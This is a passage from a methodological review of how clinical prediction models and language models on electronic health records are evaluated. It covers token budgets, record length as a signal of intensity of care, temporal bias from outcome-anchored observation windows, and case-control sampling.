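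The results depended on the task. For listing the scans a patient had during the stay, OpenAI's o4-mini had an F1 score of 73 with 60 retrieved passages and 22 with 8,000 tokens of recent notes. F1 combines the share of listed scans that are correct with the share of true scans that are listed. Scans happen throughout a stay, so the last few notes miss most of them. Retrieval came close to the model's score of 77 with 128,000 tokens. For identifying the main diagnoses, retrieval was slightly worse than recent notes of the same length, at 40 compared with 41, probably because the latest notes repeat the important diagnoses.

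The third task was to reconstruct which antibiotics a patient had taken and when. Retrieval's advantage over recent notes depended on the token budget. The score, which measures how well the predicted dates overlap the true ones, was 0.57 for retrieval and 0.40 for recent notes at the smallest budget, 3,000 tokens. At the largest matched budget, 8,000 tokens, the scores were 0.59 and 0.55. Testing only at 3,000 tokens would have greatly overstated the benefit of retrieval at 8,000.

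These tasks involve finding information, which is different from predicting an outcome. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, removed copied and template text from notes, then took the latest 32,000 tokens of either the original or the shortened notes. In the two Stanford groups, the procedure removed about 30% of the text, so the 32,000 tokens could reach further back. The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.751 with the shortened notes versus 0.747 with the originals for severe bleeding after childbirth, and 0.803 versus 0.802 for readmission within 30 days. The extra history did not help these models, though it could only have made a difference for patients with more than 32,000 tokens of notes. As a control, the researchers also removed random passages of the same total length. Language models extracted facts less accurately from those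 notes than from notes without the copied and template text, so the choice of what to remove mattered.

A prompt can also contain notes from other patients. One method is to show a language model the notes and outcomes of five similar patients before asking about a new one. An earlier study reported that this raised the AUROC for one cancer from 0.742 to 0.813. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on 11 cancer groups from MIMIC-IV in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*. They added a control with five random patients, which keeps the number of notes and outcomes the same and changes only how similar the patients are.

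Using similar patients as examples gave an average AUROC of 0.818 for death within 90 days of discharge, and using random patients gave 0.809. The discharge summary alone gave 0.858, so both kinds of example made the ranking worse. A better search model recovered about half the loss. The wording of the question also mattered, since the summary alone gave only 0.828 with the original method's instruction. Comparing that prompt with one containing examples would have changed the wording, the presence of examples and their similarity together.

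Accuracy, by contrast, rose from 75% with the summary alone to 83% with either kind of example. With the summary alone, the model predicted death for 36% of patients, but 16% died. Adding examples lowered the predicted share to 18%. Zhan and colleagues then raised the cut-off for predicting death without adding examples, which gave an accuracy of 86.5%.

### When economy with tokens is an advantage

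FiLM uses few tokens, so it fits more history into a 1,024-token window, and a matched re-run removes that advantage. The original comparison is the fair one for deciding which method works best in a fixed window, because shortening FiLM's history would penalise it for good design. The matched run tests whether FiLM learns more from the same events, which is the relevant question when researchers claim that an encoding captures numbers better.

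Window length is also partly a choice. The developers of a two-token method could give it 2,048 tokens, enough to hold at least as much history as FiLM holds in 1,024, but this would take about four times the computation in a standard transformer. FiLM's advantage is then that it needs less computation, and the clearest way to show this is to report how much computation each method uses to reach the same score.

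Matching events can also favour the less efficient model. Mistral needed a context window nearly eight times as long to read the same events as the code-based transformer. It takes 301 milliseconds per patient, compared with 8.8 for the transformer, so its 0.021 lead requires about 34 times the running time. The extra time might not matter to a hospital that makes one prediction per admission, but it might matter to one that updates every patient's risk each minute.

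Unequal token budgets are appropriate when cost is the main question. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval, with about 50,000 tokens per patient, to filling the model's whole context window with recent notes. Retrieval found at least as many of the relevant facts and would cut the cost of running the benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 by 86%. The saving is a good reason to use retrieval, but the comparison does not show that retrieval selects better than keeping only the latest 50,000 tokens would. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained the most from retrieval, with the share of facts found rising by 0.18, but a small model may do better with any shorter input.

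*DistillNote* (2025) reports that summaries with 79% less text kept the AUROC for heart failure within 1.2% to 4.0% of that for full notes. This result indicates how much predictive performance a hospital would lose by storing or processing less text. Testing whether the summariser chose well what to keep requires a comparison with the same notes cut to the length of the summaries.

Increasing the token budget is another useful check. In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) asked questions about dialogues built from MIMIC-IV records. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 71% correctly with the full dialogue, 70% with the five most relevant visits and 50% with a 500-token summary. Doubling the summary's length did not remove its weakness on questions about trends and comparisons, so the small budget was probably not the only problem.

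*EHR2Path* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2025) reports how much history each version of its model covers and how many tokens it receives, which makes the trade-off between them clear. The task was to predict which events a hospital would record for a patient in the next hour. The version given the last hour as plain text used 380 tokens on average and reached an F1 of 0.64 over all events. The version given a learned summary of the whole history, which compressed an average of 9,823 tokens into 220, reached 0.76. Its higher score with fewer tokens is good evidence that the summary uses its space well. The version given the last 24 hours as plain text scored slightly higher, at 0.78, but needed 1,365 tokens.

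The 220-token figure leaves out some of the computation, because another pass of the model has to read the full history to produce the summary. The summary also lost information that mattered for some outcomes. When Pellegrini and colleagues used the models to simulate the next day in intensive care, the summary-only version identified none of the patients who died. Adding the last 24 hours of text raised the share identified to 16%.

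## Record length and intensity of care as predictors

Giving every model the same events makes a comparison fairer, but all the models can still use the number of events in a patient's record. That number alone predicts the outcome, because hospitals see and test sicker patients more often.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients with short records, of whom 10 die, and 1,000 with long records, of whom 90 die. A rule scores every long record 1 and every short record 0, without using any diagnosis or test result. Of the patients who die, 90% have long records, compared with 48% of the survivors, so the rule's AUROC is 0.71 with ties counted as half. A model that reads every event can also pick up record length, and its AUROC does not show how much of its performance comes from it.

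### Test orders against test results

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much of this signal comes from the act of ordering laboratory tests. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen over one year at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 common tests, they picked one result at random from every patient who had the test that year. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records showed the patient as alive three years after the year ended.

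The first analysis used only whether a patient had had a test, not its result, and adjusted for age, sex and race. Having the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of those, patients who had the test were more likely to die, with some of the highest odds for blood gas tests. For the other 22, patients who had the test were less likely to die. These include cholesterol tests and the prostate test PSA, which doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups. A longer record can therefore also be a sign of good preventive care.

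The researchers then compared two sets of predictors for each test. The first contained the result and any flag marking it as abnormally high or low. The second contained the hour and weekday of the order and, for patients who had taken the test before, the time since the previous one. White blood cell counts show why the second set is so informative.

| White cell result | When the test took place | Alive three years later |
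|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| High | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous one | 78.9% |
| High | At least a year after the previous one | 95.3% |
| Low | At least a year after the previous one | 97.4% |

Doctors rarely order a blood test at 4 am, or twice in one day, unless they are worried about the patient. Early-morning tests are also more common among inpatients, but this explained only part of the effect of the hour of the test.

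For 174 tests, either the timing or the result predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone, and timing did better than the result for 118 of these. The best single predictor was most often the time since the previous test. When Agniel and colleagues repeated the analysis with readmission within 30 days as the outcome, timing did better for 56 of 70 tests.

These models were deliberately simple, each using one test and no diagnoses or drugs. The comparison shows that timing carries a lot of information, but not how much it would add to a model that already has the rest of the record. For 127 of the 210 tests with a usable previous result, a model with both timing and results did better than a model with either alone.

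### Long records in pretraining

Foundation models can also learn more from patients with long records than from patients with short ones. A common way to pretrain them is to join all the patients' timelines into one long stream of tokens and train on windows drawn from it at random. A patient with 10,000 tokens then supplies about 100 times as many training examples as a patient with 100.

*Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* examines this practice on MIMIC-IV. With the ETHOS token scheme, the median record has 338 tokens but the mean is about 1,270. The most common record length is near 100 tokens, but the typical training token comes from a record of about 10,000 tokens. The mix of token types also changes as records get longer.

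Outcomes are more common among patients with longer records, partly because the researchers grouped patients by the length of the whole record, including events after the prediction time. A return to intensive care, for example, lengthens the record. Only the number of events before the prediction time can be a fair predictor.

Placidi and colleagues then varied how much each patient contributes to training. If patient $i$ has $M_i$ tokens for the model to predict, the patient's target share of the training examples is

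$$\pi_i(\alpha) = \frac{M_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j M_j^{\alpha}}$$

Each patient's share of training is proportional to record length when $\alpha = 1$, as in the joined stream, and the same for every patient when $\alpha = 0$. The researchers' best method used $\alpha = 0.8$, which gives a record 100 times as long about 40 times the training.

Over five training runs, that method raised the average AUROC on four MIMIC-IV tasks from 0.844 to 0.849 and the AUPRC from 0.486 to 0.499. The AUROC gain is about as large as the variation between runs. In the single-run search for the best $\alpha$, the AUROC was 0.861 at $\alpha$ = 0.8 but about 0.846 at 0.75 and 0.845 at 0.85, so the peak at 0.8 is probably partly due to chance.

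The method also sorted patients by record length, which put similar patients next to each other in the stream. A simpler method, which changed only the patients' shares and drew each window from one patient, had an AUROC of 0.839, slightly below the joined stream. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that favouring long records harms a model. It does show that next-token prediction error, a standard measure of pretraining quality, can be misleading. This error was lowest at $\alpha = 1$, but clinical predictions were not best there. The researchers measured it on windows from a joined stream, which also gives long records the most weight.

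### Why scores by record length mislead

Papers often split test patients into groups by record length and report a score for each group. The groups contain different patients, so a difference in score between them can't be attributed to the amount of history alone.

Grouping patients by record length affects AUROC and AUPRC differently. In the example of 2,000 patients, the rule based on length has an AUROC of 0.71 overall but 0.5 within each group, because everyone in a group gets the same score. Any model that relies on length will tend to have a lower AUROC within groups than overall. AUPRC is usually higher in the group with long records, even if the model is no better at ranking those patients, because random guessing gives an AUPRC of about 0.01 among the short records and 0.09 among the long ones.

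Two studies that predicted the diagnoses at a patient's next visit found opposite trends with record length. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Modeling with Temporal Graphical Representation on Electronic Health Records*, used insurance claims from about 566,000 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All three models they examined did better on patients with two to eight visits than on the test set as a whole. They concluded that long histories are harder to predict from.

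Hettige, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Cascade and Structural Modelling of EHRs for Granular Readmission Prediction*, sorted MIMIC patients into four groups by number of visits, from at most two to 11 to 20. Every model got better at predicting both the next diagnoses and the time of the next visit as the number of visits grew. They described patients with short histories as a "cold start" problem, in which the model has too little to learn from.

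A visit means different things in these datasets. In MIMIC, visits were hospital stays, and patients had fewer than three on average. A patient with more than ten probably has a chronic illness whose diagnosis codes recur at each stay, which makes the next set easy to predict. The claims data include outpatient care, with more than nine visits per person. There, a patient with a few visits may be returning for the same lung condition each time, while one with dozens may be seeing several specialists, and the next visit could be about any of their problems. Neither study tested these explanations, but they show how predictions could improve with more visits in one dataset and worsen in the other, even if a longer history itself has no effect on them.

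Hettige and colleagues also compared whole datasets. Their model's top ten guesses included 61% of the next visit's diagnoses for heart failure patients, who had 18.5 visits on average, and 34% for MIMIC patients, who had 2.7. They attributed the gap to MIMIC's shorter histories and more varied patients. The measure also contributes to the gap, because an average MIMIC visit has about 13 grouped codes, too many for ten guesses to cover, while an average heart failure visit has three. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the number of correct guesses by the number of guesses or the number of true diagnoses, whichever was smaller.

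In *ObGynLongBench*, Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 1,500 multiple-choice questions about clinical decisions, based on the records of 976 pregnant patients at one Chinese hospital. When the models received the full record up to the decision, accuracy fell steadily across four groups of increasing record length. Answers to questions with longer records also made less use of the relevant evidence, as judged by another language model.

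A pregnancy record grows as the pregnancy advances, so long records mostly come from decisions made late in pregnancy, and these decisions may be harder. The researchers also asked every question with only the records from the day of the decision, which keeps the patient and the question the same. Fourteen of the 17 models did better with the full record, by 0.1 to 6.7 percentage points. The other three did worse, by 0.8 to 6.8 points.

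Xiang and colleagues suggest that the models with short context windows could not handle the full records. This is only part of the explanation, because two other models with 131,000-token windows did better with the full record, and the average record had only 31,000 tokens. For three Qwen models, replacing the full record with about 4,300 tokens of retrieved passages lowered average accuracy from 59.6% to 58.9%, which makes it less likely that length alone caused the fall across the groups. But retrieval can miss evidence, which may have hidden some benefit from the shorter input.

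The researchers had a third version of each question that gave the model only the relevant facts. Accuracy on this version in each of the four groups would help distinguish between the two explanations. If accuracy fell on this version too, the questions with long records would be harder in themselves.

Truncating the same patient's record, as Zeng and colleagues did for lung cancer, gives a better estimate of how much older history improves prediction. Some of the gain from a longer record may still come from the amount of care it shows. A simple test is to give the model the truncated record plus the number of events in the full one. If this recovers most of the drop in score, the longer record helped mainly through its length, and the content of the older events mattered less.

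### Checks for a length signal

The easiest check is to train a simple baseline, such as logistic regression, using only each patient's number of events, visits, laboratory tests and drug orders before the prediction time, along with the time since the first event. The baseline uses the same patients and labels as the main model. Separate counts for each type of event are better than one total because, as Agniel and colleagues found, some tests are associated with better survival.

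This baseline leaves out which diagnoses or tests the patient had. That makes it stricter than the code-count model that Wornow and colleagues included with EHRSHOT, which they describe as simple but competitive. Their model also adds each code to the totals of its broader categories. Ten entries for heart failure reflect the patient's illness as well as the amount of care, so a good score for that model doesn't show that record length alone is enough.

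Suppose the stricter baseline has an AUROC of 0.78 and two full models have 0.85 and 0.86. Both full models clearly use more than the amount of care, but the second model's lead of 0.01 could come from using the amount of care a little better. To find out, researchers can sort patients into narrow groups $g$ by event count and compare only patients in the same group:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{matched}} = \frac{\sum_g n_{g+}\,n_{g-}\,\text{AUROC}_g}{\sum_g n_{g+}\,n_{g-}}$$

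Here $n_{g+}$ and $n_{g-}$ are the numbers of patients with and without the outcome in group $g$. The rule based on record length scores 0.5 on this measure. If the second model still scores higher than the first, differences in event count do not explain its lead. Comparing the two models within groups is sound because both are scored on the same patients, but comparing one model's scores across groups is misleading.

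Another check is to make all the records equally long. *How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?* does this in a synthetic task that tests whether a model can count. Montgomery and colleagues inserted one kind of laboratory test many times into each patient's real record, and the label depended on the number of insertions. The test values came from the same distribution for both labels, so a model could not use them to predict the label. If the number of insertions averages 45 for one label and 55 for the other, with a standard deviation of 10, a model that counts perfectly has an AUROC of about 0.76. Records with more insertions would also be longer, which would let a model guess the label from the total length, so Montgomery and colleagues added filler laboratory events until all the records were about the same length.

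Filler is harder to use with real outcomes. Padding a 400-event record with 600 copies of a special filler token lets the model infer the original length from the number of copies. Laboratory events borrowed from other patients would hide the length better but add false information about the patient's health.

Researchers could instead keep the latest 200 events of every patient and leave out anyone with fewer. This equalises record length but not the intensity of care, because the dates still show whether the 200 events took two days or five years. To equalise intensity too, they would have to remove the dates. This may reduce performance only slightly, if at all, since Guo and colleagues found that models given only the order of events did slightly better than models with separate tokens for time.

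The check closest to Agniel and colleagues' comparison removes the test values and keeps the orders. For their three clinical tasks in Denmark, Montgomery and colleagues used a baseline model that received diagnoses, drugs, procedures and the name of each laboratory test, but not the test results. Adding the results changed the AUROC only modestly, and the change varied by disease and method. Some of the gains were statistically significant.

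This agrees with the finding in Boston that orders hold much of the information, but there is another possible explanation. The models predicted cancer 3 to 12 months ahead and stroke from 14 days to 12 months ahead. By then, doctors may already have responded to an abnormal result with a diagnosis or prescription, which the baseline could use. Montgomery and colleagues note that results may matter more over shorter periods. When predicting death in intensive care within a day or two, a model without blood results would probably lose much more performance.

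A third run with no laboratory events would show what the orders contribute, measured as the difference between that run and the run with names only. The difference between names only and names with results shows what the results contribute. When a method uses separate tokens for a test and its value, removing the values makes room for more history in the input, which could hide part of what the values contribute.

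### Whether intensity of care is a legitimate predictor

Agniel and colleagues argue against treating the timing of tests as noise. A doctor who orders a test at 4 am has considered the patient's complaint, appearance and examination, and the coded record often contains none of these in any other form. A hospital that wants to rank its own patients by risk has good reason to keep test timing as a predictor.

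A prediction based on intensity of care may only reflect what the staff already think. If a model gives a patient a high risk because the doctors have ordered six tests since midnight, those doctors learn little from the alert. It could still help a manager who is planning beds or a specialist team that has not seen the patient. The best way to test whether a model adds anything for the doctors is to compare its predictions with their own risk estimates.

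A second objection is that the score can mislead people who act on it. Test orders reflect illness but don't cause it, so ordering fewer tests would not make a patient safer. And if a high score leads staff to order more tests, the new orders can raise the next score even when the patient's condition has not changed.

The strongest objection is that the signal depends on local routines. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on ordering patterns might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, and that researchers would need to update it as practice changes. They cite a study in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. A model trained before the payments began would be applied to longer records with more diagnoses, without any matching change in patients' health.

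The relationship between record length and risk can reverse. Cancer patients who live far from a treatment centre have less screening and worse outcomes, so for them a short record can mean higher risk. A model that learned to associate short records with low risk would underestimate their risk, and an average AUROC over all patients could easily hide the error.

A model that relies on the number of encounters can misjudge risk when moved to another dataset. According to Wornow and colleagues, EHRSHOT has about 95 times as many encounters per patient as MIMIC-IV but only 2.3 times as many events. In MIMIC-IV, ten encounters suggest a very ill patient, while the average patient in EHRSHOT has 136, many of them probably routine. A model that learned from MIMIC-IV to associate many encounters with high risk would overestimate the risk of most EHRSHOT patients.

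Whether a paper should remove the signal therefore depends on its claim. Intensity of care is a fair input for a model that ranks patients at the hospital where it was trained, as long as routines there stay stable. A paper that claims the model has learned from physiology, or that it will work elsewhere, needs to show that the model's performance advantage remains after the checks for record length and test orders.

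## Observation windows measured back from the outcome

The checks so far leave the prediction time where the researchers put it. In many studies, that time depends on the outcome itself.

Researchers who want to predict a rare disease often start with the patients who developed it. They count back a fixed interval, such as six months, from each patient's diagnosis date and give the model the records from before that point. Patients without the disease have no diagnosis date, so the researchers assign them another date, such as that of a random visit. In this case-control design, patients with the disease are the cases and the others are the controls.

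A doctor can't reproduce this window, because nobody can count back six months from a diagnosis that hasn't happened. To use the model as it was tested, the doctor would have to pick out the patients who are exactly six months from diagnosis and those who will stay healthy, which is what the model is supposed to predict. In a real clinic, future cases are anywhere from a week to many years from diagnosis. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call the resulting error temporal bias.

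An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a blood marker turns positive six months before doctors diagnose a cancer, and is positive in 10% of people who don't have the cancer. A study that observes each case three months before diagnosis will find the marker in all the cases and 10% of the controls. For a yes-or-no marker, the AUROC is the average of the share of cases it flags and the share of controls it doesn't flag. Here those shares are 100% and 90%, so the AUROC is 0.95.

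Now suppose a clinic tests everyone on 1 January and follows them for two years. If the diagnoses are spread evenly over that time, only a quarter of the future cases are within six months of diagnosis on the test day. The marker flags all of those and 10% of the other future cases, 32.5% in total, and its AUROC is 0.61.

### Childbirth predicted from insurance claims

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect using childbirth as the outcome because how it develops is known. A woman's records start to show signs of a birth only after she becomes pregnant, about nine months before delivery. They used 2015 claims from the US insurer Aetna for 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 women, matched by age and ZIP code, who did not give birth that year.

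They gave every woman two observation windows. The case-control window was one month of records, three months before the birth or, for controls, before a matched date. The cohort window was January 2015 for everyone. They then trained two models, a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's events in order. They ran both models in three designs:

| Design | Window in training | Window in testing | AUROC compared with the other designs |
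|---|---|---|---|
| Case-control throughout | Three months before birth | Three months before birth | Highest |
| Case-control, then cohort | Three months before birth | January | Lowest |
| Cohort throughout | January | January | Intermediate |

Yuan and colleagues plot the AUROCs without printing the values, but the order is clear and is the same for both kinds of model. The women and their labels did not change between designs, so the change in window alone explains the drop in AUROC.

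The neural network beat logistic regression when both were tested on case-control windows, but lost to it when the same trained models were tested on the January records. A researcher who saw only the first test would have recommended the more complex model, which does worse in practice. The network had probably learned more of the detail of late pregnancy, which is of little use for a woman who is in her first weeks or has not yet conceived.

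Most of the lost performance came from births that the models missed. Women who gave birth from October to December were barely pregnant in January, if at all, and the models trained on case-control windows predicted with high confidence that they were controls. Models trained on January records gave them less certain predictions, which is more appropriate because the records contain almost no information about the outcome. If births were spread evenly from February to December, these women would make up 27% of the cases. Even a model that ranked every other case perfectly could then reach an AUROC of only about 0.86, because its ranking of these women would be close to random.

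In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Predictions With Observational Data*, Yuan (2020) explains why the case-control task is so much easier. A woman who gave birth must have conceived some months earlier, so choosing the window by the birth date guarantees that every case is already pregnant. A prediction made in January, by contrast, has to cover all the women who might or might not conceive. A better model can't make up for this, because the training data never contain the earlier part of the path to the outcome.

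Childbirth is an extreme case, since the signal appears almost all at once. The cohort test is also only partly realistic, because half of the women in it gave birth and the controls were still matched.

Temporal bias can also exaggerate the association between a single risk factor and an outcome. The INTERHEART study measured lipoprotein(a), a blood protein, in patients who had just had a heart attack. Yuan and colleagues simulated what the study would have found had it measured the patients at random earlier times. When they assumed that levels had risen gradually from those of healthy people, the association with heart attacks shrank to between 17% and 64% of its reported size. It stayed close to the reported size only when they assumed that levels had jumped at the very start of the progression to the heart attack and then remained high. These results depend on the assumptions about how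 levels changed, because nobody had measured the patients earlier.

### Admission or the event as the starting point

Hospital predictions have the same problem on a scale of hours. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, used 49,909 adult admissions from MIMIC-III, 5,244 of which ended in death. They trained a linear model on summaries of data from the 12 hours before the prediction time, which was 12 hours after admission in one version and 24 hours before death or discharge in the other.

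Training and testing with the second version gave an AUROC of 0.963. This is an easy test, because a patient who will go home tomorrow has usually recovered, while one who will die tomorrow is often very ill. The same model did significantly worse when Sherman and colleagues tested it at 12 hours after admission.

They also trained models to make repeated predictions throughout the stay, which is how a hospital would probably use them. They tested these models at regular intervals from admission. The model trained on windows counted forward from admission had an AUROC of 0.882, compared with 0.831 for the one trained on windows counted back from death or discharge. This gap of 0.051 is a fairer measure of how much the wrong training windows hurt performance than the drop from 0.963 to 0.882, because the 0.963 comes from one prediction per patient and the 0.882 from many.

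The results for low blood potassium were similar. A model trained and tested on windows that ended 12 hours before each potassium test had an AUROC of 0.897. When tested every 12 hours from admission instead, it scored 0.740, while a model trained on that schedule scored 0.829.

The 0.829 may itself be too high. When no potassium result was available at the end of the 12-hour horizon, Sherman and colleagues used the latest earlier result as the label. That result may already have been known at the prediction time, in which case the model only had to repeat it.

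Even when windows are counted forward from admission, the choice of training examples affects performance. Patients with long stays supply more examples, and drawing six at random from each patient instead raised the AUROC for death from 0.882 to 0.900. A model trained only on data from hour 12 scored 0.821 when it made predictions throughout the stay. Training times should therefore cover the times when a hospital would use the model.

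### Four ways to set up sepsis prediction

In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) compared five standard algorithms, training each under four set-ups with different prediction times and always using 12 hours of data as input. The data came from 19,976 admissions to general wards in Denmark, 6.25% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

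In the set-up anchored to the outcome, the model made its prediction exactly 12 hours before sepsis started, or 12 hours before a random time for patients who never developed it. In the second set-up, it predicted every six hours whether sepsis would start in the next 12 hours. In the third, it made the same prediction whenever staff carried out a routine early warning assessment, which scores patients on their vital signs. The table gives the AUROCs.

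| Algorithm | 12 hours before sepsis | Every six hours | At staff assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees | 0.906 | 0.566 | 0.719 |
| Random forest | 0.860 | 0.612 | 0.742 |
| LightGBM | 0.815 | 0.624 | 0.774 |
| XGBoost | 0.777 | 0.756 | 0.779 |
| Logistic regression | 0.752 | 0.703 | 0.735 |

Extra Trees, a method that averages many partly random decision trees, was the best algorithm when the window depended on the start of sepsis and the worst in the other two set-ups. XGBoost went from fourth to first, though its score hardly changed. A fourth set-up, which made predictions every six hours but only after a patient showed some organ dysfunction, produced the same ranking as the plain six-hour schedule.

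Temporal bias probably explains only part of the drop in Extra Trees' performance. Lauritsen and colleagues tested each model under the same set-up they had trained it on, so the training data changed along with the test data. With a prediction every six hours, there was one positive example for every 750 negative ones, compared with one for every 15 in the anchored set-up. Some tree methods learn poorly when positive examples are so rare. Testing the anchored models on the six-hour schedule, as Yuan and colleagues did with the January records, would have separated the two effects.

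Models trained on the anchored window also associated higher oxygen saturation with a higher risk of sepsis, which is medically wrong. The relationship was different under the other three set-ups, and Lauritsen and colleagues suggest that the design of the anchored set-up may have introduced this association.

Many published sepsis models have this design. Of the 19 earlier studies that Lauritsen and colleagues list, nine placed the prediction time at a fixed interval before the start of sepsis, or used a variant of this. The scores from these nine studies can't be compared with those of models that make predictions on a schedule.

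### How recent cancer studies choose their windows

Because cancer is rare, most studies of early detection still start from the diagnosis. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (Park, Pang and colleagues, 2025) predicted 26 types of cancer from the records of a Columbia University hospital and of All of Us, a US research programme that enrols volunteers. For patients with cancer, the observation window ended exactly 12 months before the first recorded diagnosis. For controls, it ended 24 months before the last medical condition in the record, to reduce the chance of including people with undiagnosed cancer.

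The end of the window depends on later events for both cases and controls, but the rules for setting it differ. If most controls still attend the hospital, their windows end about two years before the data end, while the cases' windows are spread over all the years of the database. A model could then separate the groups partly by changes in coding practice. The controls' longer interval has a good purpose, but it also means the groups differ in how the researchers chose their dates as well as in their health.

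Park and colleagues also moved the windows of both groups back by two more years. For XGBoost using diagnoses, drugs, procedures and demographics, this lowered the AUROC from 0.872 to 0.866 for breast cancer and from 0.749 to 0.732 for pancreatic cancer. These small drops suggest that the model relies mostly on long-standing risk factors rather than first symptoms. They do not rule out an effect of the date rules, because both groups' windows moved by the same amount.

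At three years, MOTOR, a foundation model that learns to predict the time until future events, had an AUROC of 0.845 for pancreatic cancer, compared with 0.732 for XGBoost. MOTOR also received laboratory results and clinical observations, which XGBoost did not. The neural network's lead in the childbirth experiment reversed when the window moved, so confirming that MOTOR's lead would hold in a clinic would require a comparison on fixed dates.

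In the TrajOnco study, Zeng and colleagues used more similar rules for the two groups. They ended each case's record one year before diagnosis and each control's record one year before a random visit. The case windows still depend on the diagnosis date, so the test includes no one who is three months or three years from diagnosis. The AUROC of 0.785 for lung cancer applies to patients exactly one year before diagnosis, and would differ for a screening programme that tests everyone who comes in on a given day.

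### Re-anchoring the prediction time

The most direct check is to choose a prediction time that anyone could identify on the day and repeat the comparison. For hospital patients, this can be a fixed number of hours after admission or regular intervals after it. For outpatients, it can be a calendar date or a particular visit. In *Design matters in patient-level prediction*, Reps, Ryan and colleagues used a patient's first visit in a given year, and they argue that researchers can rewrite any case-control prediction problem to use this kind of prediction time.

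The researchers then include everyone eligible at that time and label them by what happens during the prediction horizon. They should rebuild the inputs and rerun every model in the comparison, because the effect differs between models. Rerunning only the best model would have missed XGBoost's rise from fourth place to first.

Testing the original model at the new prediction times shows how well the published version would work in practice, and retraining it at those times shows what the method can achieve. In the childbirth experiment, the original models did worst and the retrained ones regained some of the lost performance. If the ranking of the models changes after retraining, the leading model's original advantage depended on the observation window.

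Another check is to vary the gap between the end of the observation window and the outcome. Zeng and colleagues tried gaps from six months to five years for 15 types of cancer, and performance generally improved as the gap shrank. For liver and lung cancer, the improvement levelled off at one year. For colorectal cancer, the AUROC was substantially higher at six months than at one year, so the same model would look much better in a study that used the shorter gap.

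These results can also give a rough estimate of performance on a fixed date. On any given day, future cases are at different distances from diagnosis. If $w_k$ is the share of them at gap $k$, and the same model and controls are used throughout, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{date}} = \sum_k w_k\,\text{AUROC}_k$$

In the blood marker example, the AUROC is 0.95 for the quarter of cases in their last six months and 0.5 for the rest, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.61. The estimate is only approximate if the controls' dates move with the gap or the researchers retrain the model at each step.

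Albu and colleagues warn that a model tested too close to the event detects an outcome that staff already know about, such as death when a family has decided to withdraw a ventilator. A longer gap does not always prevent this, because the recorded diagnosis date can be late. In Park and colleagues' breast cancer model, a code for an absent breast was among the strongest predictors even three years before the first recorded cancer. Some patients with that code had probably had cancer before.

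A partial correction is to make the two groups' windows more alike. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, October 2025) introduces CAREBench, a benchmark that uses one prediction time per hospital episode. The researchers select patients so that time since admission has a similar distribution in those with and without the outcome. This stops a model from using the length of the stay as a clue. But selecting the examples requires knowing the outcome, so the scores do not show how a model would perform on everyone in the ward at a given hour.

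### When case-control sampling is sound

Using all the cases and only some of the controls is a reasonable way to save time and money, as long as the prediction time does not depend on the outcome. In a nested case-control design, researchers first define a cohort and its prediction times, then keep everyone who develops the outcome and a random sample of those who don't. Sampling the controls at random leaves the AUROC the same on average but raises the AUPRC.

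The predicted risks also become too high, but this is easy to correct. If the researchers keep every case and a random fraction $f$ of the controls, a predicted risk $q$ corresponds to a true risk $p$ given by

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = f\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If a disease affects 1% of people and a study has equal numbers of cases and controls, $f$ is 1/99, so a predicted risk of 50% becomes 1%.

Matching the controls to the cases is riskier. Reps and colleagues rebuilt two published case-control models on US insurance claims and developed a cohort version of each. They then tested all four at patients' visits in a later period, predicting outcomes over the next three years. For type 2 diabetes, the case-control model had an AUROC of 0.733 and the cohort model 0.727. For dementia, the case-control model had 0.560 and the cohort model 0.897.

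The dementia study matched controls to cases by age and sex, and the diabetes study matched them by location and time enrolled. Age is one of the strongest predictors of dementia, but a model can't learn this from groups matched by age. That is probably the main reason for the low score, though the two dementia models also used different look-back periods. The case-control model used records from two to three years before the diagnosis, and the cohort model used records from the year before the visit. Both case-control models were poorly calibrated, meaning their predicted risks did not match how often the outcome occurred.

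Matching also changes the score when it affects only the test patients. When Zeng and colleagues tested the same model on lung cancer patients with 250 unmatched controls per case instead of one matched control, the AUROC rose from 0.785 to 0.871, which they attribute mostly to age.

When researchers have only case-control data, for example because collecting more measurements would cost too much, Yuan and colleagues suggest choosing the interval before the outcome at random for each case, with a maximum long enough to cover the whole progression from health to disease. Another option is to take several windows from each case and weight them by how common each stage is among real patients.

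The timing of the window does not matter for predictors that never change. A person's inherited genetic variants are the same 20 years before a diagnosis as on the day of diagnosis, so a model that uses only these variants has no temporal bias.

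## Inputs that already reveal the outcome

A test can be unfair even with a prediction time that anyone could identify on the day, such as 24 hours after admission. If the observation window runs past that time, the model receives entries that staff made because the patient was dying or about to go home.

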